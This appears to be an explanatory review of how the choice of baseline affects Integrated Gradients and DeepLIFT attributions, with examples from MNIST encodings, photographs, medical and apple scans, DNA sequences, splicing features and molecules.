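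A realistic baseline helps, but it does not guarantee a realistic path. The midpoint between two real photographs looks like a double exposure. Averages can be unrealistic too. If 40% of patients smoke and the data record smoking as 0 or 1, the average is 0.4, a value no real patient has. DeepLIFT does not use the points in between, but it still needs the network's activations on the baseline. Some variants of IG keep the baseline and take a different path.

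### What a zero stands for

Many implementations default to an all-zeros baseline, according to Sarpong and Commey. What the zeros represent depends on how the data is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black.

The first network read pixels on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second read the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. It had the same weights as the first network, and only the constants in its first layer were different, to cancel the shift. For example, if a neuron in the first network computes 3p + 1 from a pixel p, its counterpart computes 3q + 4 from the shifted pixel q = p − 1. A white pixel gives 4 in both cases. The two networks therefore had the same output and the same gradients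 for every digit, and both were 98.3% accurate.

IG produced different attributions for the two networks when the baseline was all zeros, but identical attributions when every baseline pixel was set to the lowest value in the data. In the first encoding, zero is black, so a white stroke differs from the baseline and the background does not. In the second, zero is white, so the strokes receive no attribution and only darker pixels can receive any. The lowest value is black in both encodings (0 in the first and −1 in the second).

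Kindermans and colleagues then found a shift that the lowest-value baseline did not correct for either. They added a checkered pattern to every image and again adjusted the constants to cancel it. A uniform image of the lowest pixel value no longer represented black, because the pattern had shifted some pixels more than others. The checks appeared in the attributions from both baselines. In another test, they calculated a shift that would make a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit, and kept it small enough that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in IG's attributions with either baseline.

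"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" proposes a requirement called input invariance: an attribution method should respond to a transformation of the data only if the model does. The paper singles out sound and language as particular concerns, because a person can see that a cat doesn't belong in the explanation of a digit but might not notice a similar error in the explanation of an audio model.

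Normalizing photographs also changes the color that zero represents. *Adapters Strike Back* (2024) gives the two common methods. ImageNet normalization subtracts the average red, green and blue intensities (0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1) of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and divides by their standard deviations (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). Inception normalization uses 0.5 for all six numbers.

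| Encoding | An input of zeros | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | Black | 0 |
| Pixels from −1 to 0 | White | −1 |
| ImageNet normalization | The average colour, a slightly warm grey | −2.12 red, −2.04 green, −1.80 blue |
| Inception normalization | Mid-grey | −1 |

Researchers use this preparation with IG. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), for example, describes ImageNet normalization followed by IG from Captum, a software library for attribution. A black baseline then requires the three negative numbers in the table, because zeros would give grey.

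The same problem occurs with tables of measurements, where people often standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the house-price example, a baseline of zeros would then represent the average house, and the scores would change even though nobody had chosen a new baseline.

### Transforming the baseline with the data

One objection to Kindermans and colleagues is that they re-encoded the images but kept the baseline at zero. They compared each digit with black in one network and with white in the other, so the attributions should differ. On this view, a user who transforms the data has to transform the baseline in the same way.

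A formal version of this idea appears in Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, whose first author also co-wrote the IG papers. It is affine scale invariance, the axiom about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. If T shifts or stretches a feature and T⁻¹ reverses this, the axiom requires

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

Here A is the attributions, and F∘T⁻¹ is the model adjusted to take inputs in the new units. The idea is older than IG. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves it for a family of methods that includes the cost-sharing rule behind IG.

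In the MNIST experiment, shifting the baseline along with the input leaves the scores unchanged. If m is the shift, the new input is x + m and the new baseline is x′ + m, so their difference is still x − x′. Every point on the line between them also moves by m, and the adjusted network has the same gradient there as the original network had at the old point. IG therefore returns the same scores whether m is a constant, a checkered pattern or an image of a cat. DeepLIFT does too, because every neuron after the input features has the same activations for the input and the baseline as before.

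Kindermans and colleagues noted that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods. One method, PatternAttribution, was unaffected by every shift in their tests because it calculates its baseline from how the data vary. They still regarded such fixes as case by case and called for research into baselines that are reliable in general.

The reply shows that IG's formula is not at fault, but users can still make the mistake. Someone who receives a file of numbers between −1 and 0 cannot tell from the numbers whether 0 means white, and software that fills in zeros does so whatever 0 means. The reply also assumes that the user had a suitable baseline before the transformation. Converting a baseline to the new encoding preserves the color it represents, whether that is white or black.

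It also covers only shifts and stretches. Scientists often take logarithms of quantities such as rainfall or gene activity, and a straight line between two logarithms is a curve in the original units. Suppose the market stall model takes the logarithms of crates and price as inputs and still outputs the takings. Even with the week-old baseline converted to logarithms too, IG's scores change from −4 and 6 to about −3.4 and 5.4. They still sum to 2, but they differ because IG follows a different path between the same two days. Shapley values for this baseline would stay the same because they use only each feature's starting and final values.

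Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, extend the concern from re-encoding the data to rearranging it. They study networks whose output stays the same when, for example, someone slides a picture sideways or renumbers the atoms of a molecule. If a picture of a T-shirt slides to the right, the attributions should slide with it. They prove that gradient-based methods behave this way when the transformation only rearranges the features and leaves the baseline unchanged. In their experiments, methods that used random baselines did not. In one case, the network gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after the move, but the explanation changed.

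Their first guideline is therefore to use a baseline that the model's symmetries leave unchanged. If shifting an image sideways doesn't change a network's output, this rules out an average photograph with a bright sky at the top left. Plain black, white and grey images all meet the guideline, so it doesn't determine which of them to use.

### Zero and mean baselines on simulated data

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real photograph or patient, so it is hard to tell a bad method from an unsuitable baseline. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, avoided this difficulty by generating data from formulas of their own. One of them was

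Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ has an average of 2. If a network learned this formula exactly, a case with X₂ = 1 would give X₂ a score of 1 against a baseline of zero and −1 against a baseline of average values. Koenen and Wright trained a network on 2,000 cases and applied IG to 1,000 others. The scores for X₂, X₃ and X₄, whose averages are above zero, shifted downward when they replaced the zero baseline with the averages.

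Researchers also tested how data preparation affects attributions. They generated data with 12 equally influential features, repeated each simulation 200 times, and measured how closely each feature's scores correlated with its true effects. With a baseline of zero, the correlations were lower and less stable when the effects were nonlinear and the researchers either left the features unscaled or divided each one by its largest absolute value. Numbering categories 1, 2, 3 and so on also caused trouble. A baseline of average values corrected the problem. When they standardised the features, so that zero was the average, most methods agreed closely.

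Off-distribution paths could explain part of this. If an unscaled feature takes values far from zero, the path from a zero baseline starts outside the data. The simulated effects are additive, so if the network had learned them exactly, changing the baseline would add a constant to each feature's scores and leave the correlations unchanged. Any drop in correlation must therefore come from places where the network departs from the simulation's formula.

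Methods with a single baseline of average values had significant weaknesses in a different test. Koenen and Wright generated 20 features, 10 of which had an effect, and checked whether those 10 ranked highest in each case. A very important feature scores almost nothing when its value is close to average, so it can rank below a feature that has no effect. Methods that average over many baselines did better.

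Attribution methods can rank the features of the same input differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Koenen and Wright reproduced it on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States. The methods ranked the features differently within each defendant, but for most methods other than the plain gradient, the scores they gave a particular feature still rose and fell together from one defendant to the next. Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from differences in the methods' baselines.

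That conclusion may not hold where features interact. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations contained no interactions or correlated features. The market stall has an interaction, because the effect of an extra crate depends on the price. Compare today's 2 crates at 3 euros with another day's 3 crates at 1 euro. With a baseline of (0, 0), crates score 3 today and 1.5 on the other day. With a baseline of (4, 1), they score −4 today and −1 on the other day, which reverses the order of the two days.

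## Why is a black image the usual baseline for photographs, and when does it mislead?

Changing the baseline can change which features score highest, so anyone who runs Integrated Gradients (IG) on a photograph needs a reason for their choice. Sundararajan and colleagues give two criteria in their 2017 paper, and they think a black image meets both for most photographs of objects. Black is a poor choice when darkness is part of what the network has to recognise, as with a black animal or a collapsed lung on an X-ray.

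### The two criteria

The first criterion is that the network's output on the baseline should be close to zero. Completeness then makes the attributions sum to roughly F(x), so the user can read them as shares of the output without thinking about the baseline. If a network gave "camera" a probability of 0.99 on the photograph and 0.40 on the baseline, the attributions would sum to only 0.59.

The second criterion is that the baseline should carry no signal, because Sundararajan and colleagues want every shape in the attributions to come from the input. The altered microscope photograph that scores zero for "elephant" fails this criterion because the microscope's outline remains in the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ, even where the elephant picture shows only sky.

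A black image and an image of random noise both contain no objects, but black may show edges more cleanly. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) explains that noise is riskier because the path from noise to the photograph can introduce new bright or dark spots, whereas every image on the path from black is a dimmed copy of the photograph. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a plain wall both have intensity 0.5, and the noise image has 0.9 and 0.1 there. Halfway along the path the pixels are 0.7 and 0.3, which creates an edge that the wall does not have. The network may respond to that edge, and IG would include the response in the scores. In one of the paper's examples, a noise baseline produced spurious marks outside a starfish. Averaging over several noise images reduces the problem but takes more computation.

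The case for black relies on knowing how photographs work, which the pixel values alone don't show. A camera records light, and we see most objects because they reflect it, so a picture without light shows no object. A black image is also a possible photograph, such as one taken with the lens cap on, and the dimmed images along the path look like underexposed photographs.

### Black parts of an object

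A black baseline can also mislead when all or part of the object is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies IG to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The network correctly recognised a killer whale, but with a black baseline the attributions left out the black parts of the animal. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows the same fault with a black beetle, where the middle of the beetle received no attribution but bright pixels in the background did.

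With a black baseline, pure black pixels score exactly zero, and dark pixels score lower than bright ones with the same average gradient. For example, a pixel of intensity 0.05 gets one nineteenth of the score of a pixel of intensity 0.95.

A toy model shows where the credit goes instead. Suppose a network detects dark beetles on bright leaves by calculating

F = b − d

where b is the brightness of the leaf and d is the brightness of the beetle, both between 0 and 1. For a black beetle on a white leaf, b = 1 and d = 0, so the output is 1.

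| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Score of the leaf | Score of the beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network uses the contrast between the beetle and the leaf, so both matter equally. All three baselines are blank images with an output of zero, and they meet both criteria. But all the attribution goes to the leaf with the black baseline and to the beetle with the white one.

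Grey looks best here only because nothing in the picture is grey. With a baseline of any constant colour, pixels of that colour score zero. A baseline that varies across the image can also have this fault. Xu and colleagues used a black-and-white copy of a baboon photograph as the baseline, which differs from the original only where there is colour, and the attributions concentrated on the animal's pink face and bottom. With a black baseline, the attributions emphasised its lighter parts.

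Kapishnikov and colleagues combine the attributions from a black and a white baseline. A pixel of intensity x lies at a distance of x from black and 1 − x from white, and these always add up to 1, so every pixel has some distance from at least one baseline. However, the two differences have opposite signs. In a linear model where a pixel has gradient g, the average of its two scores is

½ [g × (x − 0) + g × (x − 1)] = g × (x − 0.5)

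In a linear model, averaging a pixel's scores from a black baseline and a white baseline gives its score from a mid-grey baseline, which is zero for a mid-grey pixel. In a real network, the gradients along the path from black differ from those along the path from white, so the two scores may not cancel. But using both baselines does not guarantee every pixel a fair score, even though every pixel differs from at least one of them.

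### When a score of zero is right

One can defend the black baseline by arguing that black pixels should get zero attribution because black stands for an absent feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts that giving absent features no credit is central to what a baseline means, but asks how users can then avoid giving zero importance to a colour that matters.

A black baseline is defensible when black occurs only where there is nothing to see. A retinal camera has a round field of view, so its pictures often have black corners. These corners are the same for healthy and diseased eyes, so a user would want them to score zero.

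The black baseline fails for the killer whale because a black pixel in a photograph can mean either that no light came from that part of the scene or that a black surface there absorbed most of the light. The pixel value is the same in both cases, so IG treats both as absence.

Whether the whale's attributions are wrong depends on what the user wants to know. With a black baseline, IG divides up the change in output between a black image and the photograph. If the user wants to know what the light in the photograph contributed, zero is the right attribution for the black skin, which contributed nothing directly. But most people who look at such a map want to know which parts of the picture made the network recognise a whale, and they would wrongly conclude that the skin did not matter. The map may also mislead them about the rest of the picture, because completeness requires the other pixels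 to account for the whole difference in output, as the leaf does in the toy model.

### Four replacements for black

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tries four other baselines for photographs.

The maximum distance baseline is the valid image that differs most from the input. Each colour value below the middle of the range becomes the highest possible value, and each one above the middle becomes the lowest. Every value therefore moves by at least half the range, so no colour scores zero just because it matches the baseline. However, the baseline shows the whale in negative, with its outline intact. It keeps too much of the photograph to represent missing information, and the network might still recognise the whale. Similar pixels can also get very different scores. Values of 0.49 and 0.51 get baselines of 1 and 0, so with the same average gradient their scores are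 about equal in size but opposite in sign.

A blurred copy of the photograph replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This assumes that a missing pixel would have looked like its surroundings, which matches what people mean when they say they can't make something out. Blurring changes edges and fine texture most, so this baseline tends to give them higher scores. A pixel in the middle of a large even area hardly changes and gets a score close to zero. A blurred baseline would therefore highlight the boundary between the whale's black and white patches but could still miss the middle of a black flank. The user also has to decide how strongly to blur.

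The uniform baseline sets every pixel to a random value from the full range. This assumes that nothing is known about a missing pixel, not even that it probably resembles the one beside it. In any single noise image, some pixels will be close to their real values and receive almost no attribution, which leaves random specks in the map. Kapishnikov and colleagues add that the map changes with every run. Averaging over many noise images removes most of this variation. In a linear model, though, the average score is again g × (x − 0.5), because the noise averages to mid-grey.

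The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph, at a strength the user chooses. It assumes that a missing pixel would have had a value near its real one. The noise is centred on each pixel's own value, so it puts no colour at a disadvantage, except that values have to be cut off at black and white. With weak noise, the baseline still shows the whale, so the output may hardly differ between baseline and input, which leaves IG little difference to divide among the pixels. In a linear model, the scores would average out to about zero, because the noise would raise each pixel as often as it lowered it. With very strong noise, the baseline approaches the uniform one.

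Both noise baselines treat neighbouring pixels as independent, although neighbours in photographs are usually alike. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests this may be why averaging over Gaussian noise gives smooth maps. The noise stops the network from relying on one pixel to represent a whole group, so credit spreads across the group. The article does not name a best baseline.

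The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the example of a black camera and concludes that random noise often seems to be a better baseline than a black image. Xu and colleagues compared the two baselines on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They measured AUC, the chance that a random pixel inside the box scores higher than a random pixel outside it.

| Baseline | 9,684 photographs of objects | 141 retinal photographs |
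|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.710 | 0.828 |
| Noise | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| Black and white combined | 0.729 | 0.818 |

Noise and black baselines scored the same. A combination of black and white scored slightly better on objects and slightly worse on the retinal photographs, where the marked regions were signs of disease. Noise had the best F1, another measure of overlap, on the retinal photographs, at 0.344 compared with 0.307 for black. These averages do not support a general preference for noise. They could hide large differences on pictures of black objects, because most objects are not black. A network may also use evidence outside the box.

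### Images in which dark has a meaning

In medical images, dark areas often carry information about the patient. This is least true of retinal photographs because they are ordinary colour pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for them in their 2017 paper, which examined a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Some signs of the disease are pale deposits, but bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels appear as dark spots.

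In their example, the edges of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, from which they infer that the network focuses on the boundary. If the lesions were dark, the baseline could also have produced this pattern. Suppose a pixel inside a dark lesion has an intensity of 0.2, healthy tissue there would have 0.5, and the network's output for disease falls as the pixel gets brighter, with a gradient of −1. With a black baseline, the pixel gets an attribution of (0.2 − 0) × (−1) = −0.2, as though it were evidence against disease. With healthy tissue as the baseline, it gets (0.2 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.3.

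Geiger and colleagues compared baselines on three kinds of medical data: pressure recordings from the gullet, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. They trained a classifier for each and applied IG to 80, 263 and 277 cases of disease, respectively, with the diseased region marked. Among other measures, they calculated the share of total attribution that fell outside this region, where lower is better.

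They also generated a healthy version of each patient's image to use as a baseline. One method was to compress the image into a short code, then adjust the code until the decoded image was classified as healthy. The other was to add noise to the image, then use a second model to remove the noise while steering the result towards a healthy image.

| Baseline | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
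|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones (white) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Generated healthy image, from a code | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Generated healthy image, from noise | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A black baseline did well on the brain scans, where a contrast agent makes most of the tumours bright. It was much better than white, blur or noise and not far behind the generated images. The empty space around the head may have helped, since it is black in such scans and rightly scores zero. Black was worse than both white and blur on the chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where air has leaked into the space around the lung and can appear as a dark area. The gullet recordings fit this pattern less neatly. Zeros did slightly better than ones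 there, even though some of the disorders show up as missing pressure, which zeros resemble.

One of the two kinds of generated image had the lowest score on each of the three datasets, and Geiger and colleagues found its advantage on this measure statistically significant in all three. The advantage was small for the X-rays, where 85% of the attribution still fell outside the marked region. The measure also depends on agreement with doctors, and a network may have learned to use something that doctors would not mark.

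Healthy images from other people were a weaker substitute. When Geiger and colleagues used the average of all healthy brain scans as the baseline, 83% of the attribution fell outside the tumour, a larger share than with black. They explain that healthy images can differ from the patient's in structure and intensity as well as in the absence of disease. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* also uses an average baseline, made from the brain MRI scans of its control group. This may suit dementia better than tumours, because dementia shrinks the brain and the fluid that fills the gaps is dark on a common type of scan, so a black baseline would give that fluid almost no attribution.

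A study of apples tests the two criteria more clearly. Schut, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal CT Scanning for Explainable Early Detection of Postharvest Disorders*, scanned 80 Braeburn apples prone to turning brown inside during storage. They then cut the apples open and graded the browning from 1 (none) to 4 (severe). CT measures density, and badly browned tissue can lose so much density that it appears black.

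They trained four networks to estimate the grade, two from CT slices and two from radiographs, which are flat X-ray images. For each kind of image, one network detected browning that was already there, and the other predicted it two weeks ahead. A neutral output here is 1, the grade of a healthy apple, and not 0. They compared three baselines: black, an input of zeros after normalisation, and a scan of the same apple before storage, which they aligned with the later one. The networks gave these outputs:

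| Network | Black | Zeros after normalisation | Earlier scan, apples that stayed healthy | Earlier scan, apples that turned brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, detection | 1.12 | −13.64 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| CT, prediction | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.55 |
| Radiograph, detection | 1.38 | 614.50 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| Radiograph, prediction | 826.45 | 46,903.21 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

One radiograph network's output for the black image was 826.45, on a scale that ends at 4. The attributions for an apple with a grade of 4 would then have to sum to 4 − 826.45 = −822.45, so they would mostly explain the network's odd response to black. The other radiograph network's output for black was a nearly neutral 1.38, so users need to check the output for black on every network.

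The CT detection network passed the check with 1.12, but its attributions were misleading. In an apple with severe browning, two black spots were strong signs of the disorder, but IG gave them no score because they matched the baseline. IG could highlight them with the earlier scan as the baseline. This requires an earlier scan, precise alignment and an apple that was healthy at the start. The higher outputs for apples that later turned brown suggest that some early signs were already present. The test sets were small, with 15 apples for detection and 10 for prediction, all from one orchard.

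Black baselines remain common in medical imaging. *Explainable AI-driven diagnosis model for early glaucoma detection* uses one for retinal photographs, and *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* uses an all-black volume for brain scans of people with Parkinson's disease. *3D deep convolution neural network for radiation pneumonitis prediction*, a study of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, confirmed that its network made no prediction on a black CT image. This check is good practice, but the example of the apple with black spots shows that a baseline can pass it and still hide the disorder.

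Microscopes shine light through a stained slice of tissue from below, so empty glass looks white and densely stained cells look dark. A black baseline therefore resembles dense staining rather than an absence of tissue. Networks for these slides often don't work on pixels directly. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), the input is a set of small patches, each converted into a list of numbers. A baseline of zeros may have an unintended meaning in this format, and the dataset average tends to resemble whichever class is more common. The method therefore compares slides that contain a tumour with patches from slides that do not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that a poor baseline can distort attributions on tissue slides and recommends that studies report which one they used.

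Black pixels in the same satellite image can represent either a real measurement or missing data. Water absorbs near-infrared light, so a flooded field is almost black in that band. If a flood-mapping network's predictions were explained using a black baseline, the flooded pixels would get almost no score. Many image files also use zero for places that the satellite did not cover, where a score of zero would be correct.

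## What serves as a baseline for DNA, molecules and physical measurements?

An input of all zeros can be a valid image, a black photograph, but it does not represent a possible stretch of DNA or a possible molecule, and no living person could have a blood test with all-zero results. Researchers who use Integrated Gradients (IG) or DeepLIFT on such data have had to work out what an input with nothing of interest looks like in their own field.

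### DNA as numbers

A DNA sequence is written in four letters, A, C, G and T. Networks take numbers as input, so researchers use one-hot encoding, which turns each position into four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is there and a 0 for each of the other three. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). A sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers.

An all-zero input breaks this rule because it has no letter at any position. Suppose one network adds 1 to its output if a certain position holds an A, and adds nothing for any other letter. A second network adds 11 for an A and 10 for any other letter, then subtracts 10. Every real sequence has one letter at that position, so the two networks always agree, and no training data could favour one over the other. With a baseline of zeros, though, the A gets an attribution of 1 in the first network and 11 in the second.

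In some encodings, four zeros stand for "N", the symbol for an unknown letter. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, a study of genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's disease, interprets its all-zero baseline this way. That is reasonable if the training data contained many Ns, but if it contained none, the network's output for a thousand Ns in a row is unreliable.

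### Letter frequencies and a simulated test

For most of their DNA experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues used a different baseline, which set the four numbers at each position to the shares of A, C, G and T in background DNA (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3). This compares each letter with an average letter. In the example above, the A scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in the first network and 11 − 10.3 = 0.7 in the second. The scores match because the baseline's four numbers at each position add up to 1, as they do in a real sequence. The baseline still isn't a real sequence, since no position can be 30% A.

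"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested DeepLIFT on artificial DNA, where the right answer was known. Certain proteins regulate genes by attaching to short DNA patterns called motifs, and the test used the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. Each sequence had 200 letters drawn at random with the probabilities above, and up to three copies of a motif were then inserted at random positions. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned to predict separately whether a sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both.

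Good attributions should highlight both motifs for the "both" question and ignore TAL1 for the GATA1 question. IG, gradient times input, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less for the "both" question. Applying DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule to the fully connected layer corrected this. Gradient times input also scored weak chance matches too highly, such as CAGTTG in place of TAL1's CAGATG.

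The main test used the frequency baseline for all these methods, so it compares the methods but provides little evidence about the choice of baseline. It also suited that baseline unusually well, because the researchers had made the background by drawing letters independently at exactly those frequencies. The baseline was therefore an accurate summary of a sequence containing only background, but real DNA has more structure than independently drawn letters.

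### Why geneticists shuffle pairs of letters

Neighbouring letters in human DNA are not independent. A C followed by a G is much rarer than the frequencies of the two letters would suggest, except in certain stretches, many of them near the start of genes. The proportion of G and C also varies from region to region. A network can learn these patterns, and if the baseline doesn't reflect them, the attributions will mix their effects with those of the motifs that geneticists usually want to find.

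Shrikumar and colleagues also got sensible results by shuffling each input sequence several times and averaging the scores over the shuffled copies. Geneticists now usually do this with dinucleotide shuffling, which rearranges the letters but preserves the count of each pair of adjacent letters. For example, GATTACA contains the pairs GA, AT, TT, TA, AC and CA. GACATTA contains the same six pairs but not GATTA, one of the short sequences that proteins such as GATA1 bind. An ordinary shuffle might produce ATACGTA, which has the same letters as GATTACA but includes the pair CG, which the original lacks.

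In *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT*, an online discussion with one of the method's developers, a reply signed Av gives the general principle that the baseline should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the ones they do. *UniChrom*, which predicts contacts between distant stretches of DNA, applies this principle to genomics through dinucleotide shuffling. The shuffling preserves the proportion of G and C and the frequencies of pairs but disrupts motifs, so differences in the output should come from the motifs. To make this choice, geneticists had to know already that regulatory proteins recognise short patterns, and that overall composition can affect a prediction without being what they were looking for.

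A shuffled baseline also hides how much the network's output depends on the sequence's composition. Suppose the output for a sequence is 5, of which 2 comes from a high proportion of G and C and 3 from a motif. Shuffled copies have the same composition but no motif, so the network outputs 2 for them, and the attributions sum to 3. With a baseline of average composition, for which the output is 0, they would sum to 5. A shuffled baseline is therefore a poor choice for checking whether a network relies on composition instead of motifs.

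With the letter frequencies above, a single shuffled copy would keep the original letter at about 26% of positions by chance (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.26), and those positions would score zero. Averaging the scores over many shuffled copies largely solves this problem, as it does with noise baselines for photographs.

### Three DNA baselines compared

The most direct comparison comes from Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*. They wanted a test closer to real DNA than random letters with motifs inserted, so they started with 400-letter stretches of the human genome that are accessible to proteins in one of five cell lines. They located the motifs, scrambled each sequence with dinucleotide shuffling, and put the motifs back in their original positions. For each cell line, they trained two networks to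 distinguish these sequences from similarly built ones representing stretches accessible only in other cell types.

Prakash and colleagues judged the attributions by how reliably letters inside motifs ranked above letters outside them, using 10,000 sequences per cell line. DeepLIFT did consistently better with several shuffled baselines than with zeros or letter frequencies. Its scores improved with more shuffled copies, but there was little further gain beyond 20. The choice of baseline also mattered more than whether DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule everywhere or combined it with RevealCancel.

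This is good evidence against zeros, but it may make shuffling look better than it is. Dinucleotide shuffling also produced the background in these sequences, so the shuffled baselines matched it by construction, as letter frequencies had in the GATA1 and TAL1 test. In a real genome, shuffling may also destroy longer patterns that are neither motifs nor simple composition.

IG did less well than DeepLIFT, and sometimes worse than the gradient multiplied by the input. Using 20 steps instead of 10 made almost no difference, so too few steps can't explain the result. Prakash and colleagues suspect the cause is the straight line IG follows from the baseline to the input. Halfway between an A and a C, the four numbers that encode a base are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which never occurs in training. When they recorded the output along the line, it did not move smoothly from its baseline value to its input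 value, and at times it moved further away. DeepLIFT doesn't evaluate these mixtures. A realistic DNA baseline is not enough for IG, because every straight path between two different sequences passes through inputs that are not DNA.

Software has since made shuffling routine. In tangermeme's *deep lift shap*, a function for explaining genomic models, the default is 20 dinucleotide-shuffled copies of each input. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* both use 20. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses ten. Its inputs contain masked stretches of Ns, so the researchers shuffled only the real letters and left the Ns in place, which correctly gives the masked stretches a score of exactly zero.

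Other researchers still use zeros. *Interpretable deep learning reveals the role of an E-box motif* applies IG to sequences of 15 letters and justifies a baseline of zeros by noting that the input is binary. But binary input only allows each number to be 0. It doesn't justify setting all four numbers at a position to 0 together, which would leave the position without a letter. *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* uses zeros with DeepLIFT and cites earlier literature for the choice. *An interpretable bimodal neural network characterizes the sequence and preexisting chromatin predictors* uses a baseline in which all four letters are equally likely at every position. This avoids missing letters but assumes a composition that a given genome may not have.

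### Exons of zero length

Many networks in biology take a list of measurements as input instead of a string of letters. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) studied one that predicts splicing, the process in which a cell cuts segments out of an RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. Some of the segments called exons always stay in the final RNA, while others stay only in certain tissues. The network used 1,357 features of an exon and its surroundings, including lengths, motifs and how little the sequence has changed during evolution. A baseline of zeros would give the exon a length of zero, which no real exon has.

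Jha and colleagues tried to find out which features mark exons that the brain includes differently from other tissues. They sorted the features into 781 groups of closely related ones and used a statistical test to see which groups received unusually high attributions for brain exons. With IG's usual straight line, the result depended heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Significant groups, out of 781 |
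|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 |
| Decoded zeros | 73 |
| Median of exons that every tissue includes | 621 |

The decoded zeros come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each exon's features into a short code and reconstructs them. Decoding a code of all zeros gives feature values closer to those of real exons. This requires no biological knowledge, whereas the median baseline requires knowing which exons every tissue includes and that they contrast usefully with brain exons.

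The table is not a ranking, because nobody knows the true number of relevant groups, and a test that selects 621 out of 781 excludes few of them. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that finding more features isn't necessarily better, so they ran two further checks. Features chosen with the median baseline matched known splicing and brain-specific signals better than those chosen by Deep SHAP, while features from the decoded zeros did about as well as Deep SHAP. But when the researchers trained new networks on only the selected features, the predictions stopped improving after about 70 to 100 groups, so the 73 groups from the decoded zeros were about as useful for prediction as the 621.

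The failure of the zero baseline is harder to dismiss, since earlier work had already linked hundreds of these features to splicing. The straight-line path was part of the problem. When Jha and colleagues kept the zero baseline but replaced the straight line with three kinds of curved path, most of which stay closer to real data, they found 488, 85 and 24 significant groups. With the median baseline, the choice of path made little difference, apparently because a baseline among real exons kept even the straight line close to realistic data.

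They also used the method to look for something new in exons that the liver handles differently. It pointed to the binding pattern of A1CF, a protein whose role in splicing was little known. While they were preparing the paper, another group reported that mice without A1CF had altered splicing in about 80 genes in the liver. This supports the attributions but doesn't favor any one baseline, because the search combined decoded zeros and medians with all four paths.

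*Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* compares the gene activity of tumours with a baseline computed as the median of normal tissue. A baseline of zeros would be unrealistic because it would represent tissue in which every gene is silent.

### Molecules without atoms

In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a biological target. The network's input has a one-hot code for each atom's element and, for each pair of atoms, either the type of bond between them or the number of bonds that separate them. The baseline sets all these features to zero. For one active molecule, IG attributed 46% of the predicted score to pairs of bonded atoms, −3% to all other pairs, and the remaining 57% to the atoms themselves.

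It is hard to say what chemical object the baseline represents. Its atoms belong to no element, and its pairs of atoms are neither bonded nor assigned any distance. Empty space might be the closest match, but the network was presumably never trained on empty space. The path is no easier to interpret, because halfway along it a carbon atom is half a carbon atom, joined to its neighbour by half a double bond.

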